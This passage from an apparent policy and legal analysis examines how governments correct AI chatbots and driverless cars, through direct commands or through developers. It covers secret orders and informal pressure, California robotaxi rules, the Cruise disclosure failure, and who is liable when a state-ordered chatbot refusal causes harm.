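There might also have been no dispute over whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, because officials would not have needed to ask him. The record would have been less confusing, but Anthropic would have lost its chance to object before the shutdown.

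Anthropic's openness deserves some caution as evidence for the developer channel. The company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, was fighting the Pentagon in court, and wanted its best models back on sale. Publishing the order put pressure on the government and let Anthropic tell the story first. The company also could hardly have withdrawn both models without an explanation.

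An earlier, smaller correction got much less publicity. Some weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. The public seems to have learned of the request only from press reports, after the larger dispute had begun.

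## What happens when the order is secret or only a request?

When a state corrects an AI through its developer, the public may see only a company changing its own product. The health ministry could phone the chatbot's maker instead of writing, and the company could then announce a new policy on medication questions. The patient's family would find a filter, an engineer's ticket and the policy, but nothing showing that the ministry was involved.

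Informal pressure, which Americans often call "jawboning", is a state request or threat made without a binding legal order. Some informal contact is useful and involves no pressure. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Facebook asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information to post. From outside, a binding order that the company is forbidden to disclose can look the same as a quiet request. But a secret order is a document that a court can read and perhaps one day unseal, whereas a telephone call may leave no record.

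### Why thousands of pages were not enough in Murthy

In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana, joined by five social media users, sued dozens of federal officials, claiming that they had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The trial judge ordered extensive disclosure, and the case uncovered more than 20,000 pages of documents, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* One White House official, unhappy with Facebook's answers about vaccine misinformation, had written: "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

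The plaintiffs still lost. The Supreme Court, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), held by six votes to three that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case at all. Standing requires an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant and that a court ruling would help to fix. Somebody therefore had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted that person's posts on it. Each plaintiff's evidence had a gap somewhere:

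- The states cited Facebook's action against a Louisiana state representative's post, but never gave its date.
- Three doctors complained of restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, but relied on White House messages to Facebook.
- Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed a policy on hacked material that he linked to the FBI. His own declaration showed that Twitter had applied a different rule, about private intimate images.
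- Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC.

The platforms also had their own reasons to act. Facebook announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also sometimes told officials that a post they had flagged didn't break the rules.

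The ruling is narrow. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction against future pressure, and the contacts had largely died down by the time Hines sued. The Supreme Court said that in a claim for compensation, the whole question would be whether past injuries could be traced to the government. It didn't decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The blood-thinner family would have a similar problem, because any company has its own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, to keep a chatbot from recommending doses. To blame the ministry, the family would probably need to know when the official called, when the engineers started work, and whether they would have built the filter anyway.

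### What the National Rifle Association could document

Four weeks before *Murthy*, the same court had unanimously let a claim about informal pressure proceed. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), Vullo had sent the firms she regulated two guidance letters about managing the risks, including "reputational risks", of dealing with the NRA, and two insurers already under investigation had signed consent decrees with her department. In the decrees, the insurers admitted providing illegal insurance and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed policies.

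The main alleged threat was made in person rather than in writing. The NRA alleged that Vullo met privately with the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The court assumed this was true, as it must when a defendant asks for dismissal before anyone has gathered evidence. It then read the letters in light of the meeting, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains. Someone who had only the letters might have taken them for ordinary advice on risk.

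| | *Murthy* | *Vullo* |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the pressure | Dozens of officials in several agencies, allegedly | One regulator, allegedly |
| Power over the companies | Mostly indirect, such as public talk of changing antitrust law | Could investigate, seek fines and refer cases to prosecutors |
| Documents | Thousands of pages, including emails | Two letters and the consent decrees |
| Threat | Vague remarks in real emails | A specific bargain, alleged but unproven |
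| Link to the companies' conduct | Platforms had similar policies before the contacts | Insurers promised the regulator in writing to drop NRA programmes |
| What the court required | Evidence | Plausible allegations |

The *Murthy* plaintiffs had far more documents than the NRA but lost, partly because the court judged their case by a stricter standard. The NRA's case was also much simpler because it involved one official with direct power over the firms concerned. An AI case might resemble either one. A ministry that licenses a developer and telephones its chief executive looks like *Vullo*. Five agencies that keep sending suggestions to a company already rewriting its policies look more like *Murthy*.

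But in July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously against the NRA, holding that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The judges found no precedent on pressure over a non-expressive business such as underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*), so the claim ended before any court had established what Vullo said to Lloyd's. Officials who make such threats now should find immunity harder to claim, because the 2024 ruling made the law clearer.

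The *Murthy* plaintiffs, by contrast, got much of what they wanted after losing. In March 2026 the Trump administration agreed to a consent decree, summarised in the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech, and from dictating or vetoing their moderation decisions. All three may still give companies information and criticise posts. The decree covers five named platforms and no AI developers, and it does not list the White House, whose messages were among the most aggressive in the case.

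Two months later the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had settled *Berenson v. Biden*, a suit claiming that Biden officials had induced Twitter to suppress an American's speech. Its press release described the previous administration's conduct as blatant discrimination but gave no terms. Neither settlement tested the evidence. A government that condemns its predecessor has little reason to dispute claims about it, so the emails are better evidence of what those officials caused than the agreements are.

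### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company did this at the US government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. The public learned this, and much else about the request, from press reporting. The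 Information, for example, relied on two people familiar with a staff meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the plan.

Accounts of what the government did are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the partners (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026), and Altman apparently told employees much the same. Giving an official a list is very different from asking the official to approve it. In early July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a general release on 9 July. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that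 the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

Suppose that in those two weeks a hospital outside the group had suffered an attack that GPT-5.6 could have helped prevent. OpenAI would have pointed to the government's request, and the White House would have said the company made the decision. Nobody has published the request, so the hospital could not have shown which was right.

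The official relied on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Developers could also work with the government to choose those partners. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so OpenAI complied with a version of the process before its rules existed.

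The order does clearly assign one decision to the director of the National Security Agency, who uses a classified benchmark to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". It also states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing, and that the order gives nobody rights they could enforce against the government. But it doesn't require anyone to publish, or even write down, what officials ask a company to do. A customer left off OpenAI's list would have had no order or criteria to challenge.

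Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. That is a fair description of the law. But Altman discussed the release that week with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier. American courts often distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lutnick's power is well documented. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, but there is also no public record of the conversation that could rule it out.

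Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) anticipated this problem in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They described how Trump had called off an earlier signing of the order about three hours before the ceremony, after a call from his adviser David Sacks. They worried that without a formal process the government would get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. After the GPT-5.6 release, Bailey (2026) complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* of "deal-by-deal reactions" with no clear standard or public explanation. Frazier and Rozenshtein were probably right that a written voluntary process is better than none, but the one Trump signed left out the part that would have made requests traceable.

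### India's advisory and China's tests

India made its request in writing, in an advisory its IT ministry sent to companies on 1 March 2024. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government. The ministry told companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days. Three days later, the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission rule but kept a duty to label unreliable models.

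People could see who had issued the advisory, when, and what it said, so founders and lawyers could criticize it within days. Their main question was whether any law gave the ministry power to license AI models. The advisory's legal force was never very clear, because it read like an order but the ministry called it advice. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether a company had held back a model in those two weeks, because a launch delayed by the advisory would look the same as one delayed for another reason.

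China has published rules for chatbots, but companies have to work out some of the requirements themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the country's internet regulator was testing companies' models on politically sensitive questions before release. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so staff consulted other companies and guessed. This makes it very hard to establish the regulator's part in any particular refusal, because even the engineer who wrote the filter may know only that the model passed afterwards.

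### Orders that a company may not mention

US national security letters are the best-known orders that come with a gag. The FBI uses them to demand certain customer records from phone and internet companies without asking a judge first, and it can forbid a company to reveal that it received one. The letters don't change how a system behaves, so they aren't state corrections, but they show how long a gag can last.

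In 2004 the FBI sent a national security letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York. He challenged it under the name John Doe and couldn't publicly identify himself until 2010. A federal judge lifted the rest of the gag in 2015, and the public then learned that the FBI had claimed the power to demand a customer's web browsing history with such a letter. The disclosure took eleven years and a great deal of litigation, and it was possible only because Merrill had the letter.

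Since Congress changed the system in 2015, a company can require the government to justify the gag in court, and the FBI has to review gags at set points in an investigation. Companies may also publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 499.

The British government's notice to Apple is closer to a state correction, because it concerned what a product could do. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give the authorities access to encrypted iCloud backups, including backups belonging to users outside the UK. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids companies to disclose such notices without permission. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in the UK. Apple said it was disappointed but could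 not mention a notice, so without the Post's report the change would have looked like an odd business decision.

Apple challenged the Home Office in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused that request and allowed publication of the "bare details" that Apple had brought a claim against the Home Secretary and that the claim concerned the power to issue these notices. The tribunal would not confirm or deny that the press reports were accurate.

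The public has learned the rest mostly from leaks and foreign officials. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced on social media that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would have affected Americans. In October the press reported a second notice, issued in September and limited to British users' data. The Home Office declined to confirm either notice, so British customers had no statement from their own government explaining why the encryption had been removed.

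### The case for secrecy and speed

Secrecy can protect people while engineers fix a problem such as the Fable 5 jailbreak, which a detailed public notice might have advertised. Police also have reason to hide which encrypted services they can read, because suspects would switch to others. These are strong reasons to withhold particular details, often for a limited time, but they rarely justify hiding which department acted or which law it used.

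Informal requests are quick and can leave the company free to refuse. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might steal documents and leak them. Waiting for a court order before giving that warning would have been unreasonable. A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, because they believed it came from such an operation. The Supreme Court described both events without deciding whether the warning led to the suppression. If the FBI had kept a dated note of what it told each company, the note would have taken a few minutes to write and prevented years of argument about what it had said.

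### What four remedies would reveal

Officials could keep a log of their contacts with AI companies, with the date, the people involved and the request. The Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that civil society groups revised in 2021, already ask governments to report their requests to restrict content and the legal basis for them. A log would establish the order of events, which several of the *Murthy* plaintiffs couldn't do. It would not reveal the company's motives, or a call that the official chose not to enter. If the company also kept a log, an auditor could compare the two to help find missing calls.

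Some of this would take little effort. When CISA forwarded reports of false election posts, its messages typically stated that the agency would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on the platform's decision. A statement like that makes it harder for an official to threaten the company later, and a court can quote it if one does.

Delayed publication would eventually reveal the full order, including its reasons. US wiretap law similarly requires a judge to make sure that the people named in a wiretap order learn of it within 90 days after it ends, unless there is good cause to wait. An order to fix a chatbot could become public 90 days after the fix unless the ministry persuaded a judge to allow a longer delay. This would be too late for a patient harmed in the meantime, and perhaps for voters. It also wouldn't reveal requests that nobody wrote down.

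Reviewers with security clearance can immediately read everything, including evidence the public can't see. In the UK, an independent judicial commissioner has to approve a technical capability notice before the minister issues it, so one presumably approved the notice to Apple. The commissioner could test whether the notice was necessary and proportionate, but the public couldn't see the result. Reviewers are most useful for answerability if they can block the order and report to parliament, at least in general terms. This remedy works for secret orders but largely misses informal pressure, because officials don't need approval to make a phone call.

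Aggregate counts show how often a government uses a power and whether it is using it more, but not who gave an order, why, or what changed. An order that shuts off a model for hundreds of millions of people counts the same as one that blocks a single question. Cryptographers have designed proofs that could disclose somewhat more about sealed orders without unsealing them. Even without such proofs, counts would be more informative if companies could give exact numbers and list orders to change a model separately from demands for data. With bands like those for national security letters, a company would report 0 to 499 whether it had received one order to alter its chatbot or none.

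## What do driverless cars show, where police and regulators use both channels?

Officials already correct driverless cars both directly and through the developer. A police officer can stop a robotaxi with a raised hand, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take a whole fleet off the freeway by writing to the company. The officer's command often leaves good video but no written order. The DMV puts its order in writing, but the public may hear of it late and never see the text.

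### Commands on the street

California's Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to wilfully ignore an officer's signal. The 2026 rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a company to certify that its system detects and responds to road situations in compliance with that code. The car's cameras pick up the officer's gesture, or the cones and signs of a closure, and the software responds without anyone at the company having to read anything.

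This doesn't always work. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to slow all the traffic behind them. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to pass. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

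Street commands are also easy to fake. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Anyone can similarly type "this is the Ministry of Health" into a chatbot.

Officials sometimes need to move a car that has stopped. Assembly Bill 1777, a California law whose main duties began on 1 July 2026, covers this in a section reproduced by FindLaw. If a car has an on-site override system, the company must train police and firefighters to use it and let them do so in an emergency. They can also call a remote operator, who must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car or move it as they direct. The override is a direct command, while the call is a very fast version of the developer channel because it goes through the company's staff.

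### What the car records and who can get it

California requires driverless cars to have a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only, and the company must keep it for three years. If an officer waves a car into the wrong lane and there is no collision, this duty doesn't apply. The cars still film their surroundings, but the company largely decides how long to keep that footage.

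The car's footage can be better evidence of who gave an order than a ministry's login record, because it may show the officer's face and patrol car. The officer's body camera, if it was on, gives the police a second recording. So when an officer commands a car directly, the state doesn't necessarily hold all the evidence. But neither camera records the legal power behind the order or the reason for it unless the officer says it aloud.

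Access depends on who is asking:

- The DMV has the strongest powers. After an officer reports a traffic violation, it can demand audio and video of the encounter, along with the car's steering and braking commands. It can also ask for the software version and for every similar incident.
- The officer gets no such power from these rules and would normally need the company's consent or a warrant. Police in San Francisco and Arizona have used warrants to get Waymo footage for investigations of other people.
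- A member of the public can request whatever the DMV or the police hold, subject to exemptions for trade secrets and investigations. Passengers can ask the company for their own personal data under state privacy law. A pedestrian would probably have to sue and subpoena the footage.

### Notices, emergency messages and restrictions

California's written corrections go to the company, which the rules call the manufacturer.

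| Correction | What it must contain | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Alleged violation, date, time, place, number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself | 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |
| Emergency geofencing message | The area and an initial duration | Two minutes to direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area |
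| DMV restriction | The restriction and its grounds | Immediate on certain grounds, such as an imminent hazard or misrepresented safety information; otherwise 30 days' written notice |

An officer who sees a driverless car run a red light can issue a notice of noncompliance, which isn't a fine. Under the section in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The company can also dispute what happened. The trade magazine Land Line reported that critics complained the bill set no consequence for receiving a notice or for failing to report one. The California DMV has since addressed failures to report, warning in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) that a company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

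Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that a fine would add much. He told reporters that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that there is some validity to the argument that "just keeping score is enough" (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*). I think that's right only if the score is complete, which the notice procedure doesn't guarantee. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to someone from the company, and the company forwards it to the DMV. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only when there was no stop. Unless the DMV checks with the police, it therefore depends on the company to report some of the company's own violations. The notice also doesn't have to include the officer's name, which the officer has to state during the stop even though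 nobody is at the wheel.

The emergency geofencing message is the closest thing in current law to a control interface for an AI system. A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send one in response to a sudden threat to life, health, property or essential services. The two-minute limit leaves no time for a company lawyer to ask about the legal basis. If company software relays the message automatically, the sender is using the direct channel, even though the law addresses the message to the company. If a car enters the area anyway, the company can face a restriction or suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

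The required duration is useful because it stops a temporary order from becoming permanent unnoticed, although officials can extend it. But the sender doesn't have to give a name or describe the emergency, and the law doesn't require either side to log the message. The law allows any commonly available means of communication, possibly including a phone call. A reviewer who wanted to know why all the robotaxis left a neighbourhood one evening might have to rely on dispatch records that the police keep for other reasons.

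### Crash reports and recalls

Federal rules create a second set of records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It publishes much of the data, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information. California requires companies to give it the full federal report for every crash in the state, and would still require this if the federal government dropped its own rule. The state and federal governments therefore each control their own copy of these reports.

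A recall is a state correction when the regulator orders or prompts it. With driverless cars, it usually means a software update, and nobody has to bring the car in. The company must file a report that describes the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. NHTSA posts the report online, and California gets a copy the same day.

These reports can record even an informal request. When Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software in February 2023, its filing disclosed that NHTSA had asked for the recall the month before and that Tesla went ahead despite disagreeing with the regulator's analysis. No comparable document exists for the White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

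Waymo filed a recall in June 2026 after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which were to stay off freeways until they had new software (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

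### The November order against Waymo

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass the highway patrol. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction covered Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

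The public learned of the order six days later, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it and the DMV then confirmed it in emails to reporters. A department spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told the broadcaster KQED that the driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). That wording closely follows one of the rules' grounds for an immediate restriction. The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

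The department doesn't seem to have published the order, so outsiders can't see who signed it or exactly what evidence would get it lifted. Another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, posted online its August letter approving a Waymo safety plan, including the recipient's name and the decisions it relied on (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

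Waymo complied with the order and also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, but it kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The headline of Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) attributes the whole pause to California, which will have misled some readers, although the article correctly describes the wider pause as voluntary. The mistake is easy to correct because the state and the company agree on where the order applied.

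Their accounts of the spring agree less clearly. Groveman referred to "prior restrictions" after similar incidents on 18 May, while Waymo said in June that it had voluntarily restricted its freeway driving. The DMV may have restricted something else, or made the voluntary pause a formal condition. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell whether the state had already corrected Waymo once.

Waymo had a right to a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the restriction would have stayed in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appointed, would have conducted the hearing. This process lets the company put its objections on record but holds the department only weakly accountable.

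### What Cruise left out

The 2023 Cruise case is the clearest warning against relying on a company's copy of the record. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's cameras had recorded all of this, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. The DMV said the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, but that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted it. They also found that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash reports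 to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came the following year:

- California's Public Utilities Commission: $112,500.
- NHTSA: $1.5 million, for incomplete crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors: a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

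That totals about $2.1 million, very little for a company of this size. Losing the permits hurt far more. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The company had made a good record and then failed to disclose it. It helped that officials at different agencies had seen different things and talked to each other. Better recording equipment wouldn't have helped, and neither would sending the same crash report to more agencies, since each would have received the same omission. California's current rules let the DMV demand the underlying camera footage and sensor data after a crash, which is much better protection than a company's summary, though the DMV still has to know enough to ask.

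### What carries over to chatbots and agents

Some of these rules would transfer quite easily to chatbots. A control interface could reject any instruction without a precise scope and an end date, just as California's geofencing messages must specify an area and a duration. The health ministry would then have to specify the drug and when the block on dosage advice expires. The interface should also require a name, a legal power and a reason, which California's rules do not.

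A standard notice could work for chatbots too. An official who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose could send the company a form and copy it directly to the regulator, which would avoid the gap in California's system. But the incident would be harder to identify than one involving a car, which has a number plate and was on a particular street at a particular time. The official would need to save the conversation and identify the model, its version and the product it was running in. Demanding a chatbot's logs would also be more intrusive than demanding a car's footage, because the logs may contain patients' medical questions.

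Driverless cars need a permit in California, and the suspension of that permit was the penalty that mattered most to Cruise. Most chatbots don't need a permit anywhere in the United States, so a regulator that caught a chatbot company hiding evidence might be able to fine it but usually couldn't suspend its permit.

Driverless cars also make their mistakes in public. A passing driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280, whereas a patient's conversation with a chatbot normally has no witnesses. An AI agent that fills in forms on a website may be harder still to trace, since the site's owner might see only a network address. However, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation warned in a 2024 analysis of AB 1777 that even reports of robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets probably covered only a fraction of the cases, because many happened late at night and people didn't think to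 call the emergency number. Companies now have to report such stoppages every quarter.

Street policing is also local. An officer's raised hand affects one car for a minute or two, and people nearby can see who raised it, which is a decent reason not to require paperwork for every hand signal. An official who used a control interface to change a chatbot could affect millions of people for months with nobody watching, so a lack of paperwork would be much harder to defend.

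## Who is liable when a state-ordered change causes harm?

The blood-thinner patient could find out which official caused the chatbot's refusal and still receive no compensation. Governments are immune from many lawsuits, and companies can sometimes argue in their defense that they were obeying the law. In the United States, the patient may have the least chance of compensation when the ministry gave a precise, lawful order in writing and the company followed it exactly. The patient would have a better chance in Germany, where the law can make the state pay when the company doesn't have to.

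The ministry could have caused the refusal in three ways. An official could have instructed the model through a control interface, the ministry could have sent the developer a formal order, or someone could have telephoned the developer and asked. In the US, the "ministry" would be the federal health department.

### Did anyone owe the patient an answer?

In all three versions, liability is hard to establish because the chatbot gave the patient no advice, rather than bad advice, and American courts rarely hold anyone liable for failing to help a stranger.

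The patient could argue that people had come to rely on the chatbot. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had failed. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run the lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. The comparison fits a ministry's own helpline best, but still imperfectly, because a captain who sees no light may not know there should be one, whereas the patient could see that the chatbot had declined.

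Product liability is another route. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product, although a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in 2025. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. It requires a manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

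The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier generally falls under the old directive of 1985, which doesn't mention software. Even under the new rules, the developer might argue that the patient's complaint is about information, not a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it printed a harmful health tip. A court could also reduce the compensation because the patient guessed the dose.

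Suppose the patient gets past all of this. The next problem is whom to sue.

### Version one: the ministry instructs the model

Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue a state without its consent. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, explain that until 1946 someone injured by a US federal employee usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act then gave the government's consent to many such suits. The government paid out about $525 million under the act in fiscal year 2022. The patient would sue the United States rather than the official, because the act protects federal employees from personal liability for ordinary negligence at work.

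The main obstacle is the act's discretionary function exception. Courts first ask whether the official had a choice, or whether a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do. If the official had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that can involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If it was, the patient loses, even if the official chose badly. A decision to stop dosage advice because people had overdosed, even though others would be left without an answer, is very likely to fall under the exception.

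At the second step, courts ask only whether the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis", not whether the official actually did any such analysis. Unfortunately, this means a ministry with no record of its reasons is as well protected as one with a careful file.

The patient has two ways around the exception. One is to show that the official broke a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the plaintiff alleged that a federal agency had licensed a polio vaccine without first getting the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the agency had no discretion to skip that step. If a regulation required a pharmacist to approve every change to dosage advice and the official hadn't asked one, the patient would have a similar case. The most important evidence would be the ministry's rulebook and a model log showing that the change went through without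 approval.

The other way is to show that the official made a slip rather than a policy choice, for example by selecting the wrong drug from a menu. The law on this point is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes a case in which a GPS device led FBI agents to the wrong house, where they broke down the door and held a family at gunpoint. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected one of the government's defences but left the lower court to decide whether the discretionary function exception covers such a mistake. Two justices doubted that it does.

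The government also can't be held strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, and it isn't liable for an employee who carefully carries out an invalid regulation, as Congressional Research Service (2008) notes. It isn't liable for its independent contractors either, so if a contractor's employee typed the instruction, the patient would normally have to sue the contractor.

German law has no such general exception for policy decisions. Under Article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the Civil Code, the state pays when an official deliberately or negligently breaches a duty owed to the injured person. Officials have discretion, but a court can check whether they exceeded it or ignored something important. A ministry that never considered people who had missed a dose would be vulnerable to a claim, so a file showing that it did consider them would help its defence.

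The patient also doesn't have to name the official, as long as it is clear that someone at the ministry was responsible. A shared login wouldn't defeat the claim. The hardest part is probably showing that the ministry owed its duty to individual patients and not just to the public.

The developer may also be liable, even when the state changes the system directly. The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer responsible for changes within its "control", which includes changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A developer that builds a control interface for the ministry has arguably consented to whatever the ministry does with it. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The developer could answer that the law forced it to build the interface, and no court has decided the point.

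### Version two: the ministry formally orders the developer

In the US, the government loses little of its immunity by sending the developer a letter ordering a change instead of changing the AI itself, because deciding to send the letter is just as much a policy choice. But the letter makes the developer a second possible defendant, with money to pay damages and its own defences.

The best-known defence belongs to government contractors. A company that builds and runs the ministry's patient helpline would be one, while a company that merely receives a regulator's order about its own chatbot would not. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required an outward-opening hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a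 design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions, which apply to the blood-thinner filter roughly as follows:

1. *The government approved reasonably precise specifications.* "No dosage advice" is vague. The ministry's later reply confirming that this included missed doses is much more precise.
2. *The product conformed to them.* The refusal about missed doses conformed. But the filter also hid the poisons helpline's number, which nobody had ordered.
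3. *The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.* A letter from the company warning that patients without an answer might guess their dose would satisfy this.

A company can hardly prove any of this without documents. The third condition also gives it a reason to report risks in writing. The Supreme Court included that condition because a manufacturer might otherwise protect itself by keeping quiet about them.

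Vague orders offer little protection from liability. The *Boyle* judgment uses the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer could add a safety feature required by state law and still fulfil the contract, so the contract doesn't excuse leaving it out. Judge Smith of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled similarly in a case about flooding after Hurricane Katrina. A contractor working for the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans lost the government contractor defence because the Corps's specifications weren't reasonably precise.

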